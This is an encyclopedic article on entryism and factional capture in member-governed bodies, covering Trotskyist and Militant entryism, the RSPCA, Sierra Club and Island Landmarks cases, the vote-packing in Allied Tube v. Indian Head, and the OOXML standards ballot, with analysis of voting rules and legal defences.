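# Entryism and factional capture in member-governed and open-source AI institutions

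## What entryism is and how voting rules make it possible

Entryism is a tactic in which an organised group joins an institution to take it over or redirect it. The word comes from the socialist politics of the 1930s, but the method can work on any body that admits newcomers and gives them a say in its decisions, such as a party, charity, trade union, standards committee, online encyclopaedia or open-source software project. Successful entryism ends in factional capture, which means that one organised minority controls the institution's decisions. Many captures involve no entryism, because the faction's members had already belonged for years.

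Entryism matters to artificial intelligence because members, volunteers or sponsors govern much of what the field shares, including software libraries, technical standards and some tests of AI models. A group that wins control of one of these governing bodies gets its name, money and infrastructure without having to build them.

Joining an organisation to change it is not in itself suspect. Members of a charity, for example, may recruit their friends and put up a slate (a group of candidates running on one platform). Three questions help to tell this ordinary campaigning from a takeover: whether the newcomers hide that they act as a group, whether someone outside the institution directs them, and whether they oppose its stated purpose. No single answer settles a case, and the answers differ for the two campaigns that gave entryism its name and its reputation.

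### The French Turn and Militant

After riots in Paris brought down the French government in February 1934, the country's Socialist and Communist parties formed a united front against fascism. The Communist League, a small group of followers of the exiled Russian revolutionary Leon Trotsky, was not part of it. In *The League Faced with a Turn*, Trotsky (1934) told the League's members that their ideas were correct but useless in isolation. He urged them to enter the Socialist party, accept its discipline, form a faction and win over its left wing. He thought the party's leaders might refuse them but most local branches would not. Some objected that a workers' party must be independent, and he replied that the League was still an embryo, and "an embryo needs covering and nourishment in order to develop". He still aimed for a new party and a new International, and even held out the hope of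 repeating the Tours congress, at which, as he told it, the whole French section had gone over to the Communists' Third International.

The League voted for entry that August, a move that became known as the French Turn, and announced it in print. Its declaration, *Why We Adhere to the SFIO* (La Vérité, 1934), promised discipline to the Socialist party (SFIO) and asked only that the League have the same right as any other tendency to defend its ideas. The members were entering "with our program and our ideas" and "without any ulterior motives". The founding case of entryism was therefore open, but it did have outside direction, since Trotsky proposed the move and led the international opposition to which the League belonged. Its purpose is harder to judge, because both sides wanted socialism but the League meant either to turn a parliamentary party into a revolutionary one or to leave with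 a piece of it. The Trotskyists did best in the youth wing and the Paris branches, and one of them won a seat on a national committee in 1935. The party's leaders began to expel them, and in early 1936 they left with only about six hundred people.

Militant, a British group of the same descent, practised entryism for far longer. A handful of Trotskyists in the Labour Party founded the newspaper *Militant* in 1964, and by 1972 its supporters had a majority on the national committee of the party's youth section. By its own count, Militant had 464 supporters in 1973, 1,621 in 1979 and 4,300 in 1983. Labour's National Executive Committee received a report on the group's methods in 1975 but voted 16 to 12 to do nothing, as many members feared a return to what they saw as McCarthyism. A second inquiry, in 1982, found a centrally controlled organisation inside the party, with 64 full-time staff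 besides its five editors. Party rules barred any group that had its own programme and propaganda, its own branches, its own candidates or a foreign allegiance. The committee banned Militant in December 1982 and expelled the editors two months later.

In Militant (1983), the editors denied having anything to hide and complained that nobody had produced evidence that Militant was an "organisation" at all. The denial is hard to believe, since Militant had 64 people on its payroll. In Liverpool, where Militant's policies dominated the city council, suspected members admitted only to supporting the group's views, according to the 1986 press report *Kinnock wins battle to try leftists* (Papers Past).

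Militant had a better case on the question of its purpose. Its reply to the inquiry, in Militant (1982), was that Marxism had always been a trend of opinion in the party and that the rule breach was "merely the pretext for what is in fact a political attack". It pointed out that Solidarity, a group on Labour's right, also held closed meetings and was building a regional network. Labour's 1972 conference had passed a motion from Militant supporters to nationalise the major monopolies, by 3.5 million votes to 2.5 million, and several other groups on both wings of the party also broke the clause as it was written.

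Labour's method of counting votes decided the outcome. When the five editors appealed to the party conference in October 1983, two-thirds of the delegates from local parties voted against the expulsions. The trade unions cast their block votes in favour, and the editors lost by roughly 5.2 million to 1.6 million. By August 1991 Labour had expelled 219 supporters, on Militant's figures, from a group that had once claimed about 8,000, and that year the majority of the group abandoned the party.

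Charities face the same question but have no rules written for it. The Royal Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals (RSPCA), a British charity, campaigned against hunting with dogs, and around 2000 several campaigns urged hunt supporters to join and reverse the policy. The society refused 500 applications. Its chairman said that joining in concert for any overriding reason other than animal welfare "makes a mockery of this democracy", The Independent reported. The society also asked the High Court whether it could automatically bar, for two years, anyone in certain categories associated with field sports.

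In January 2001, the judge in *Royal Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals v Attorney-General* held that freedom of association includes the freedom to exclude people whose membership a society honestly believes to be damaging. But he rejected an automatic bar on applicants in a suspect category. According to the Law Gazette's *Charities* report, belonging to such a category could only create a presumption against an applicant, which the society had to invite the applicant to rebut. The RSPCA then asked 600 new applicants for more information and said that most never answered. That June it expelled the Olympic equestrian Richard Meade. Its spokesman told The Independent that the decision was based on evidence that Meade had run a group encouraging hunt supporters to join. Meade denied this and, in Farmers Weekly's *Meade slams 'prejudiced' RSPCA* (2001), accused the charity of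 using postcodes to keep country people out.

The court relied on the charity's honest belief instead of deciding whether the hunt supporters were hostile to animal welfare or only to one policy. Hostility to purpose is therefore the weakest of the three tests in practice, because the people who apply it are usually the current leaders, whom the newcomers want to outvote. Secrecy and outside direction leave evidence that a third party can check, such as payrolls, instructions and membership forms.

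### Who holds the votes

A group can take over an organisation by ballot only if members' votes are binding, and many nonprofits hold no such votes. Under the D.C. Code's *Nonprofit Corporations* chapter, which governs nonprofits incorporated in the US capital, an organisation need not have members. The chapter defines a member as someone with a right to vote for directors or on fundamental changes, such as a merger or an amendment to the bylaws (the internal rules on who may join, vote, stand for office and call meetings). An organisation may call its donors "members" without giving them a vote, but the law does not treat them as members.

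An institution is member-governed when its members can change the directors or the rules by a binding vote. (In the D.C. Code, "member-governed corporation" means something stricter: the members run the organisation's affairs, and the board has only the powers they delegate.) Voting members elect the directors each year unless the bylaws provide otherwise. If there are no voting members, the sitting directors choose their successors by default. Such self-perpetuating boards are the norm among American charities.

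Nobody can take over a self-perpetuating board by buying 600 memberships and voting out the directors, because the sitting directors appoint new ones. But if a faction does gain a majority on such a board, no electorate can remove it. In a member-governed body, entrants can win control in an election, but members can vote them out in a later one.

American state laws mostly model members' rights on those of shareholders. Of the 51 jurisdictions (the states plus the District of Columbia), 46 guarantee members the right to inspect the books, 30 guarantee the right to remove directors they elected, at least for cause, and 27 guarantee that some fixed share of members can force a special meeting. California makes nearly every such right mandatory, while Utah lets an organisation waive almost all of them. Legislators meant these powers as a check on idle or self-serving boards, but organised entrants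 acquire them on the same terms as other members.

### The arithmetic of a takeover

Suppose 600 people join an organisation with 1,000 regular voters to win the five board seats up for election. Each voter may cast one vote for each of up to five candidates, and the five candidates with the most votes win. The entrants all vote for the same five candidates, so each of those candidates gets 600 votes.

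If the regulars unite behind five candidates, each gets 1,000 votes and the entrants win nothing. If the regulars instead spread their 5,000 votes evenly over eight candidates, each gets 625, and the entrants still win nothing. With nine, each gets about 556, and the entrants, whose candidates get 600 each, take all five seats even though no voter has changed sides. In general, if the regulars divide their votes evenly among *c* candidates for *s* seats, the entrants win every seat once their number exceeds *s*/*c* times the number of regulars. Against twenty evenly matched candidates, 251 entrants are enough. These figures also assume that every regular uses all five votes. If they mark three names on average, six evenly matched candidates get 500 each, and the entrants again win every seat.

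This all-or-nothing method is close to the legal default. Under the D.C. Code, the candidates with the most votes win, and members may not give one candidate several votes unless the articles or bylaws allow it.

The single transferable vote, a ranked ballot that gives seats roughly in proportion to each group's share of votes, produces a different result. A candidate wins a seat by reaching a quota, which is the number of ballots divided by one more than the number of seats, rounded down, plus one. Votes above the quota pass to those voters' next choices, and so do the votes of the weakest candidates as they drop out. With 1,600 ballots and five seats, 1,600 divided by 6 is 266.7, so the quota is 267. The entrants' 600 votes fill two quotas (534) with 66 left over, and the regulars' 1,000 fill three (801), so the entrants win two seats. Scattering their first choices hardly affects the regulars'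 result, as long as they rank one another's candidates above the entrants'.

Under the ranked ballot, the entrants can no longer sweep the board. To win three of the five seats, they would need about as many votes as the regulars cast. But the ranked ballot also lets a disciplined minority win a seat, since 201 entrants are sure of one however united everyone else is. A board that fears a sudden takeover should prefer the ranked ballot. The choice is less clear if a single hostile director could do serious damage, for instance by leaking confidential papers.

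### What lowers the price

Entrants only have to outnumber the members who vote, a much smaller group than the full membership. Suppose 1,000 of an organisation's 5,000 members regularly vote. If turnout falls to 500 in a dull year, 600 entrants win every seat, even against a united slate. Entry can also cost very little. In 2015 Labour let people vote in its leadership election for a £3 fee, a rate at which 600 votes cost £1,800. The *Daily Telegraph* urged Conservative sympathisers to pay the fee and back the candidate it thought would make the party unelectable.

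A quorum, the minimum attendance for a valid vote, gives limited protection under D.C.'s default rules. With the entrants included, this organisation has 5,600 members, so the default quorum of a majority would be 2,801. But if a meeting adjourns for lack of a quorum and later reconvenes, the members who attend the second meeting count as a quorum by default. The same statute lets members vote by proxy and sign voting agreements that a court will enforce for up to ten years, unless enforcement would violate the organisation's purposes. The stricter "member-governed corporation" by default allows neither proxies nor enforceable voting agreements.

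Waiting periods for new voters matter because members' meetings can be called on short notice. In the District of Columbia, the notice period is 10 to 60 days, according to a comparison of statutes by the law firm Pillsbury. If people can vote as soon as they join, a group can read the notice, sign up and win the election within two months. If only people who have been members for six months can vote, the group has to join much earlier, which gives existing members time to notice a jump in applications.

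Entrants also don't have to wait for the annual election. Under the D.C. Code's *Special meeting* section, the holders of 10% of the votes can force a meeting, and an organisation may raise that threshold to 25%. Ten per cent of 5,600 is 560, so the 600 entrants could force a meeting by themselves, but at 25% they would need 1,400 signatures. In California the threshold is 5%, or 280. Unless the organisation has fixed another date, only people who were members on the day the demand was first signed may sign it. This excludes people who join later, but it does not stop a group that joins before starting its demand.

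Staggered terms, under which only part of a board is elected each year, slow a takeover. If the five seats come up for election two, two and one over three years, entrants who sweep the first election hold only two seats. To gain a majority they must win again a year later, against regulars who now know about them. Under the single transferable vote, the 600 would win one seat in each two-seat year and none in the third year.

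Staggered terms delay a takeover only if members cannot remove directors mid-term. In the District, members can remove directors without giving a reason unless the organisation's articles or bylaws require cause, so a single special meeting can undo a staggered board. Staggering also protects whoever holds the board majority. Once the entrants hold it, the regulars need just as long to win it back, and under the D.C. default the remaining directors, now mostly entrants, fill any vacancy.

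### Ways in without a members' vote

In 2004 the Sierra Club, an American environmental organisation, fought over entryism through its elections, but many institutions have no mass electorate. An open-source project depends on its maintainers, who can accept changes and publish releases, and the existing maintainers usually decide who joins them. On Wikipedia, volunteer administrators can block users and protect or delete pages. In institutions like these, one patient person can gain influence that would take hundreds of people to win in an election, perhaps with help from sockpuppets, which are false accounts run by someone who also acts under another name.

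A sponsor can buy a seat on a foundation's board if the foundation sells them. In a standards body, a company can pay for enough of its own people to join and win a vote, unless a balance rule limits how many votes or seats one company or interest group may hold.

Candidate rules can also decide an election before anyone votes, because whoever sets them controls who may stand and what candidates must promise first. Incumbents usually hold this power, and they can describe removing a rival as a defence against entryism.

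## The Sierra Club election of 2004 and the Island Landmarks takeover

The Sierra Club, the oldest national environmental group in the United States, had about 750,000 members in 2004. Any of them could vote for its board, but turnout the year before was only 8.7%, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Hostile Takeover or Rescue?* (2004). Members elected five of the 15 directors each spring, for three-year terms. Membership cost $25, and anyone who joined by 31 January could vote that year. A candidate needed the signatures of 360 members but no record of service to the club.

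### Immigration and the club's board

Sierra Club members had argued over population and immigration long before the 2004 election. The club took up population growth in 1965, and in 1989 its population committee recommended limiting US immigration to 507,000 people a year, about 100,000 below the level then. In 1996 the board, wanting to end an increasingly bitter debate, declared the club neutral on immigration, according to The Seattle Times' *Immigration dispute spawns factions, anger in Sierra Club* (2004). Members who disagreed formed Sierrans for U.S. Population Stabilization (SUSPS) and in 1998 put immigration limits to a vote of the whole membership, which they lost 60% to 40%.

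SUSPS then sought seats on the board. Its first two candidates lost in 1999. Ben Zuckerman, an astronomer at the University of California, Los Angeles, won a seat in 2002. A year later Paul Watson, head of the anti-whaling group Sea Shepherd, and Doug LaFollette, a former Wisconsin state senator, also won seats. The Los Angeles Times' *Election Becomes a Fight Over Sierra Club's Future* reported that the three had played down the views they later advanced during their campaigns for the board.

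Eight directors make a majority on the 15-seat board. Only five seats open each year, so a slate that starts with none needs at least two elections to win control, or three if it wins three seats a year. SUSPS already had three allies whose terms ran past 2004, so winning all five seats that year would have given it exactly eight. The Washington Times (2004) counted five sitting directors who favoured curbs on immigration, which would have made three wins enough. A majority of eight might not have lasted, because Zuckerman's seat came up again in 2005 and his side would have had to win at least one seat that year to stay in control.

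SUSPS backed five candidates in the 2004 election: Richard Lamm, a former governor of Colorado; David Pimentel, an entomologist at Cornell University; Frank Morris, a former director of the Congressional Black Caucus Foundation; Robert van de Hoek; and Kim McCoy.

Outside groups were recruiting voters by then. *A 'Takeover' Timeline*, by the Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil-rights organisation that tracks what it considers hate groups, traces the idea to 1986, when John Tanton, the founder of the lobby group U.S. English, named the club in private memos as a potential target for immigration activists. In the autumn of 2003 Tanton's Social Contract Press asked its backers to join the club and vote. An anti-immigration website made the same appeal in January, and so, according to the Center, did several hate groups. The Federation for American Immigration Reform, on whose advisory board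 Lamm sat, was more restrained and encouraged those of its members who could vote in the election to do so, according to The Nation's *Sierra Club Votes for its Future*.

About 30,000 people joined the club between late November and the January deadline, compared with about 22,000 in the same period a year earlier. Larry Fahn, the club's president, attributed the extra 8,000 to outside recruiting drives.

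### The counter-campaign and the vote

The Center warned Fahn of a hostile takeover in an October 2003 letter, but the public response began only in mid-January. Members opposed to the slate launched Groundswell Sierra, and thirteen former club presidents eventually signed an open letter. Morris Dees, a co-founder of the Center, joined the club and stood for the board, asking people to vote against the SUSPS candidates and not to vote for him. He was one of three candidates out of 17 who stood only to oppose others, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *A Bruising Board Fight*. The board voted to put an "urgent election notice" warning of an outside takeover campaign in every ballot envelope.

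Members returned 171,616 ballots, nearly 23% of the membership and the most in the club's history, according to the Associated Press' *Anti-immigrant candidates fail to win board seats* (2004). The five candidates Groundswell endorsed won all five seats. They each received between about 111,000 and about 142,000 votes, according to CounterPunch's *The Best Directors Money Can Buy* (2004). The leading insurgent received just under 16,000, according to Grist's *Sierra Club Members Reject Immigration-Focused Candidates*.

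Turnout alone does not quite explain the result. At the previous year's 8.7%, about 66,000 people would have voted. If 16,000 of them had backed the SUSPS slate, the other 50,000 would have had five votes each. Had they used all five on the eight candidates put up by the club's nominating committee, those candidates would have averaged about 31,000 votes each. The slate would have pulled ahead only if those voters had marked no more than about two and a half names each on average.

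Yet Zuckerman had led the poll in 2002, a much quieter year. The counter-campaign therefore probably changed members' views of the candidates as well as turnout. In 1998, 40% of voters had favoured immigration limits, but in 2004 the strongest insurgent received votes on about 9% of ballots.

A year later members rejected lower limits on migration by 102,455 votes to 19,898 and elected five directors who opposed any change of policy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sierra Club Members Vote to Stay Neutral in the Immigration Debate*. Staggered terms now worked against SUSPS. Its opponents held all ten seats filled in 2004 and 2005, so SUSPS could have had at most five directors after the 2006 election and could not have won a majority before 2007.

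### What the challengers said

The challengers called themselves reformers. Lamm argued that the country had added 44 million people since 1990 and that the club needed stronger population programmes. The club's own committee had recommended something similar in 1989. Karyn Strickler, who stood separately, described the election as a contest between an old guard attached to its political access and reformers who wanted more grassroots involvement. She wanted the club to stay neutral on immigration.

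Groundswell and the former presidents complained that Lamm, Pimentel and Morris had no history of involvement with the club. Watson replied in Sea Shepherd's *The Sierra Club Elections* that Pimentel had been a member since 1992 and Morris since 1998, and that Lamm had first joined in the 1960s. Both claims can be true, since someone can pay dues for years without taking part in anything. Watson also denied recruiting the three.

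The three men also objected to the accusation of racism. Carl Pope, the club's executive director, said he did not think they were racists but that they were "clearly being supported by racists". Some of the evidence for that support was thin. Club officials cited an article that urged immigration-control activists to join the club. An antisemitic website had reposted it under its own headline, to the author's dismay.

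The challengers had a stronger complaint about the ballot notice. The Los Angeles Times' *Anti-Immigration Candidates Sue Sierra Club Over Board Election* reports that Lamm, Pimentel and Morris sued in February, alleging that the club's leaders were breaking state law by spending club money to oppose them. The notice named no candidate, but they argued that it would frighten members into voting for the leadership's nominees. "You have to have disinterested elections," Lamm said. Fahn answered that he was a volunteer leader and that nobody would muzzle him. The three dropped the suit nine days later, under threat of a countersuit for legal fees.

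A second group, Club Members for an Honest Election, took up the case. Club rules limited each candidate to $2,000 of campaign spending but let people unconnected with the candidates spend without limit. The group alleged that Groundswell had sent its mailers with the winners' knowledge, according to Friedman's *Losing group says Sierra Club election unfair*. A judge thought the group might have a case but declined to halt the vote because the group could still sue afterwards. It did, and the dispute reached the California Supreme Court in 2008. The justices decided a narrow point about the state's law protecting people sued over speech and petitioning, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Supreme Court* (2008) explained, and did not settle whether the notice was fair.

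On the evidence, this was a campaign by a faction of existing members, supported by some entryists. Outside groups recruited voters, as their own appeals prove, but nobody showed that they chose or directed the candidates. The defenders also had outside help, from the Center and the online campaign group MoveOn.

The club kept its open elections. Several years earlier, some leaders had proposed requiring candidates to have at least five years' membership and to have held other posts in the club, but most of the board would not support it. As of 2016, members still elected five of the 15 directors each spring. The sociologist Leslie King concluded in *Ideology, Strategy and Conflict in a Social Movement Organization* (2008) that the club's democratic structure had let its factions go on pursuing their own agendas.

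### Island Landmarks

Island Landmarks, a small charity on Vashon Island, near Seattle, owned a farmhouse and garden that B.D. Mukai, a Japanese-American strawberry farmer, and his wife Kuni had created in the 1920s. Mary Matthews founded the charity in 1995, and it bought the property in 2000 with $400,000 in public grants. Its membership fell from about 200 to about ten by 2002, the year Matthews moved to Texas. By 2012 it was behind on its property taxes and had lost its federal nonprofit status, and the house was closed to the public. Islanders had tried to negotiate a sale in 2010, but Matthews turned them down. The county's arts agency then asked the state attorney general to dissolve the charity, without success.

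Ellen Kritzman, a founding director who had since left the board, worked out another way in with two other islanders, after reading the bylaws and consulting a lawyer. The Vashon Beachcomber's *New board takes over Mukai farmhouse* (2012) and later court documents describe the steps:

1. In May 2012 about 60 people signed a form declaring an interest in historic preservation and wrote cheques for $25, or about $1,500 in all.
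2. Kritzman paid the cheques into the charity's bank account without telling Matthews, using the account number from an old statement.
3. Eleven or twelve of the newcomers called a special meeting. The bylaws required 10% of the members, and even counting the eight people on the charity's 2010 list that meant seven.
4. They sent notice to the old directors as well, stating that the purpose included replacing the board.
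5. On 4 June the meeting voted 69 to 0 to replace the five directors with eleven islanders. The old directors stayed away.

Matthews called it a "secret scheme". Her board refunded the dues, changed the bylaws and kept control of the property, so the newcomers sued. In November 2012 a trial judge ruled against them because they had not sent the meeting notice through the charity's secretary. The state's appeal court reversed that decision in *Island Landmarks v. Matthews* (2013). It held that the bylaws let 10% of the members both call a meeting and give notice of it. But it could not tell from the record whether the newcomers were members, so it sent that question back to the trial court.

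Further evidence showed that the old directors had paid no dues for two years and had not held the meetings the bylaws required. The newcomers' lawyers argued that their clients had therefore been the only members, according to the Vashon Beachcomber's *Mukai activists win in court, secure historic farmhouse* (2015). The same trial judge now ruled for the newcomers, and the appeals court affirmed her decision in *Matthews v. Island Landmarks* (2016).

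The ruling depended on the wording of the bylaws. Membership was "open and unlimited" to anyone interested in preserving the islands' heritage, and a member had to pay annual dues. Matthews's side argued that the charity had never accepted the newcomers, but the judges replied that the bylaws did not require acceptance, according to Nonprofit Issues' *New Members May Take Over Nonprofit By Paying Dues and Calling Meeting*. Matthews's side also pointed to the secretary's duty to keep the membership list and the treasurer's duty to deposit the money, but the judges decided that these duties did not affect whether someone had become a member. They refused to defer to the sitting directors' reading of the rules. Matthews's side argued that some members had received no notice of the meeting, but it could not show that anyone left out had paid dues in the previous year.

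One more sentence in the bylaws, such as a requirement that the board approve applicants before they became members, would probably have changed the result. Nonprofit Issues, a publication on nonprofit law, recommends such a clause. It would have let Matthews's board refuse the newcomers, as the RSPCA had refused hunt supporters. The board could have added it without asking the members, because the bylaws let the directors set further qualifications by amendment. A rule against voting within 60 days of joining would also have kept the newcomers from voting at the June meeting, since they had joined only in May.

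Nonprofit Issues argues that an acceptance clause would have pushed the two sides to compromise. That seems optimistic, because Matthews had already turned down a negotiated deal and, according to the islanders, had refused offers of help and membership. The clause would more likely have kept the house under the control of directors who had stopped paying dues to their own charity. After the 2016 ruling, the islanders took control and began planning repairs.

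### Comparing the two

| | Sierra Club, 2004 | Island Landmarks, 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Members beforehand | about 750,000 | eight on a 2010 list, perhaps none with dues paid |
| Newcomers | about 8,000, by the president's estimate | about 60 |
| Minimum wait before voting | a month, from the joining deadline to the mailing of ballots | none |
| Turnout | nearly 23%, up from 8.7% | 69 votes, none from the old directors |
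| Seats open | 5 of 15 | the whole board |

Size made the largest difference to the cost. To be sure of winning all five Sierra Club seats in 2004, a bloc would have needed more votes than the top winner's 142,000. If every voter was a new recruit, their dues would have come to about $3.6 million. In 2016 the club's leading candidate won with 35,750 votes, according to the Sierra Club's *Election Matters* (2016), so the same sweep would have cost about $900,000 at 2004 dues.

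Neither case is good evidence about waiting periods. The 8,000 joined the Sierra Club before its deadline, so the deadline did not stop them. It did close the rolls for the last eleven weeks of the campaign, but for the leadership's supporters as well as its opponents. At Island Landmarks, the old members were too few to save the board even if all of them had voted.

The two contests also differed in too many ways to isolate a single cause of their outcomes. The Sierra Club's leaders had months of warning and a mailing list of 750,000 people, while Matthews learned of the newcomers only after they had joined. Two cases are too few to show how often takeovers succeed. Both left a long record because the losers went to court or the newspapers, but a board that quietly gives way to sixty new members may leave no record.

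## Packed votes in standards bodies: the US electrical code and Office Open XML

The campaigners at the Sierra Club and on Vashon Island wanted board seats, but a group in a standards body can get what it wants from a single vote on one document. Staggered board terms do not stop such a group, because it does not care who runs the institution afterwards.

A standards body publishes technical specifications, such as how an electrician may run wires through a wall or how a word processor stores a page. Many of these bodies are private, and many of the people who write their rules come from companies that make the products. In a brief in the first case below, the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission put the American total at 32,000 standards from more than 420 private organisations. The agencies accepted that standards can promote competition but warned that they can also keep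 innovative products out of a market. Private standards are formally voluntary, but governments copy them into law and testing laboratories label products according to them. If a standards body votes against a product, its maker may have few places left to sell it.

### The National Electrical Code

The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) is a private American body that had about 31,500 members in 1980, from industry, labour, insurance, medicine, the fire services and government. It revises the National Electrical Code every three years. By June 1982, 26 of 51 American jurisdictions had adopted the code unchanged, and another 19 had adopted it with amendments to an average of 12 of its 114 articles. These figures and most of the facts of the case come from *Indian Head Inc v. Allied Tube & Conduit Corporation*, a 1987 ruling by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New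 York.

A proposed change to the code went first to a panel of technical experts. A balance rule kept any single interest to a third of the panel's seats. If the panel approved the text, members commented on it and the panel considered it again. The text then went to the annual meeting, where a simple majority of those present could accept or reject it. The meeting had no balance rule, and anyone who had been a member for 30 days could attend and vote.

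Conduit is the tubing that carries electrical wires through walls and floors. Carlon, a division of Indian Head, made a flexible PVC version, which it said was cheaper to install than steel. In September 1978 it asked the association to add plastic conduit to the code. The panel first refused, then changed its mind in December 1979 after more fact-finding and field demonstrations. The members were due to vote in Boston the following May.

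Allied Tube & Conduit, the country's largest maker of steel conduit, stood to lose sales. Early in 1980 it met with other steel companies at their trade association, and they agreed to bring as many voters as possible. Allied signed up 155 people, including executives, employees, sales agents, the agents' employees and the wife of its national sales director. It paid more than $100,000 for their membership, registration and attendance. The other steel companies brought the total to 230.

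In Boston, Allied's recruits sat according to a seating chart, and group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell them how to vote. None of the recruits spoke against plastic conduit, and few had the papers they needed to follow the debate. The decisive motion, to send the article back to the panel, passed by 394 to 390 in a standing vote after an inconclusive voice vote. Allied kept its people in their seats until two in the morning, when the members approved the whole code without plastic conduit.

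The 230 were less than 1% of the association's members but 29% of the 784 people who voted. Without them the motion would have lost by 390 to 164. Even with them, five more votes for Carlon would have defeated it. Carlon had planned to send only four people and recruited no others, because the man running its campaign believed until about 18 April that the rules did not allow such a motion from the floor. By then the 30-day waiting period prevented new members from voting at the meeting, which protected the side that had already packed it.

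Extending the panels' balance rule to the meeting would not have helped either. The steel companies had 230 of the 784 votes, which is below the one-third limit of 261.

Carlon appealed, but the association's board found that Allied had circumvented the rules without violating them, and it let the vote stand. A request for an interim amendment also failed, and the 1981 code came out without plastic conduit.

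### Why the lobbying immunity did not apply

Carlon sued in October 1981 under the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law. A jury found that Allied had "subverted" the association's consensus process and unreasonably restrained trade. It put Carlon's lost profits at $3.8 million, which the Act triples to $11.4 million. The trial judge set the verdict aside because he thought antitrust law's immunity for political lobbying covered Allied's conduct. The appeals court restored the award in 1987, and the Supreme Court upheld that decision in 1988.

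The immunity dates from *Noerr*, a 1961 case about railroads' deceptive publicity campaign to turn the public and legislators against truckers. The Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act does not reach attempts to influence legislation, even underhand ones. It added that reading the Act otherwise would raise constitutional questions about the right to petition the government. Allied argued that the electrical code was effectively legislation. Its lawyers said that the "road to Albany, Phoenix and Sacramento begins at the NFPA" and that lobbying each state separately would be futile.

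The appeals court gave three main reasons for refusing. Unlike legislators, who answer to voters, a private association answers to nobody outside it. If a publisher counted as a legislature because governments copied its code into law, judges would have to decide how many governments had to copy it, and how faithfully. Allied could also have taken its case directly to the states and cities, since its own survey showed that more than half of them had amended the code or declined to adopt it.

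The Supreme Court ruled more narrowly, as the law professor Calkins (1988) explained in *Developments in Antitrust and the First Amendment*. It separated two kinds of harm. If a government adopts a rule that shuts out a product, nobody owes damages for having asked for the rule. If private action causes the harm directly, the private party is immune only where the harm was "incidental" to a valid attempt to influence government, and whether an attempt is valid depends on its "context and nature". The Court treated Carlon's claim as covering only the second kind of harm, the sales it lost because the association had not approved its product and because Allied advertised that fact. The majority concluded that packing a private association's meeting was commercial activity with a political impact.

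Allied disputed the premise. Its lawyers said that Carlon had sued over states and cities adopting the code and had raised the separate harm only after the trial.

Justice Byron White, joined by Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, dissented. He argued that conduct in pursuit of legislation was either immune or it was not, and that the majority's repeated phrase "context and nature" set no workable boundary. Calkins, who counted the phrase five times in the opinion, agreed that it contributed little to clear guidelines. White also thought that the ruling endangered the writing of model codes by more than 400 private organisations. That worry has some force, because the companies with the most to lose from a competitor's product often have the money and the motive to test it, and the prospect of triple damages might keep them from taking part.

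The majority tried to limit the ruling's effect by confining its holding to an economically interested party that exercises decision-making power over a product standard in a private association of market participants. The law therefore offers little help against most of the entryism in the charity cases. For example, the hunt supporters who joined the RSPCA were not trying to shut out a competitor's product.

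### How many recruits are too many

The ruling left open how many allies a member may bring. The justices had pressed Carlon's lawyer, Fredric Yerman, on this point at the February 1988 hearing, according to the transcript of the Supreme Court's *Allied Tube & Conduit Corporation vs. Indian Head, Inc* (1988). Justice Antonin Scalia asked about a company that recruited nobody and merely urged its existing allies in the association to attend. Yerman said that would probably not be subversion, and that steel makers could also publish a joint pamphlet against plastic conduit. Chief Justice William Rehnquist asked which rule Allied had broken. Yerman conceded that no specific rule forbade what it did, but said everyone in the association understood that a commercial interest was not supposed to dominate a vote. Asked for a cut-off, he said only that if Allied normally brought five people and had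 brought ten, there would have been no lawsuit.

One justice remarked that if the same thing happened at the Iowa caucuses, people would call it clever politics. Yerman's best reply was that otherwise the company with enough money to fill the hall would decide which new products reach the market. A justice asked Allied's lawyer, Marvin Frankel, whether the immunity would also cover a rule giving steel makers a veto over changes to the code. Frankel said he would not argue that it did, but he insisted that the real case was different because the association's higher bodies could overturn a packed vote.

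Allied's strongest argument was that burning PVC can give off toxic smoke. The trial judge told the jury there was an objective basis for concern, and the jury accepted that the steel makers' concern was at least partly sincere. Frankel argued that the packed vote had given time for a second look, and he noted that the 1984 edition allowed plastic conduit only in low buildings. Yerman answered that the 1987 edition dropped that limit.

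The safety question was still open in 1980, and the association later settled it in stages through its ordinary procedure. The packed vote did not help answer it, because most of the recruits could not have weighed the evidence. The appeals court held that objective evidence in favour of a restraint had never been a defence to an antitrust charge, so it did not need to decide who was right about the smoke.

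### Office Open XML and the two thresholds

Office Open XML (OOXML) is the file format Microsoft developed for its word-processing, spreadsheet and presentation software. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) had already approved a rival format, OpenDocument, which IBM, Sun Microsystems and open-source groups backed. Microsoft accused its opponents of lobbying governments to require OpenDocument and exclude all other formats, so making OOXML an ISO standard mattered a good deal to the company.

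Microsoft first took the specification to Ecma International, an industry association, which published it as an Ecma standard. In December 2006 Ecma submitted it to JTC 1, the joint information-technology committee of ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). JTC 1 now also oversees the writing of international AI standards. Ecma used a "fast track", under which national bodies review and vote on a finished industry standard instead of drafting one themselves. The standard ran to about 6,000 pages, and the ballot lasted five months.

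Each country has one vote, which its national standards body casts. Some countries are participating members of JTC 1, with a duty to vote, while others only observe or have no role in the committee. According to ISO (2008), bodies from 104 countries could vote on the draft, 41 of them as participating members. Approval had to pass two tests:

- at least two-thirds of the votes cast by participating members had to be in favour;
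- no more than a quarter of the votes cast by all national bodies could be against.

Neither calculation counted abstentions. The first test gives extra weight to countries that have committed to the committee's work, and the second lets a broad minority block a text those countries support.

| | Needed | September 2007 | March 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participating members in favour | at least 66.7% | 53% (17 of 32) | 75% |
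| All national votes against | at most 25% | 26% (18 of 69) | 14% |

The first ballot closed on 2 September 2007 and failed both tests, according to an ISO statement reprinted in Microsoft's *Voting on DIS 29500*. It failed the second by one vote. If one of the 18 opponents had abstained, 17 of 68 votes would have been against, exactly a quarter. The first test would have been harder to pass, because five participating members would have had to switch from no to yes.

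Microsoft's *Strong Global Support for Open XML as It Enters Final Phase* (2007) presented the same ballot as a success, with 51 members and 74% of qualified votes in favour. The percentage is accurate, since the other 26% were against, but it leaves out the participating members' test.

### Countries that changed class

The first test counts only participating members, so a country that upgrades from observer gains influence. Edge (2007), in *OOXML loses a battle*, reported that eleven countries had changed their voting class at the last minute. Michiel Leenaars of the Internet Society's Dutch chapter counted about 14 noes among the committee's 30 original members (Leenaars, 2007, *ooXML*), which gives a rough idea of the effect of these changes.

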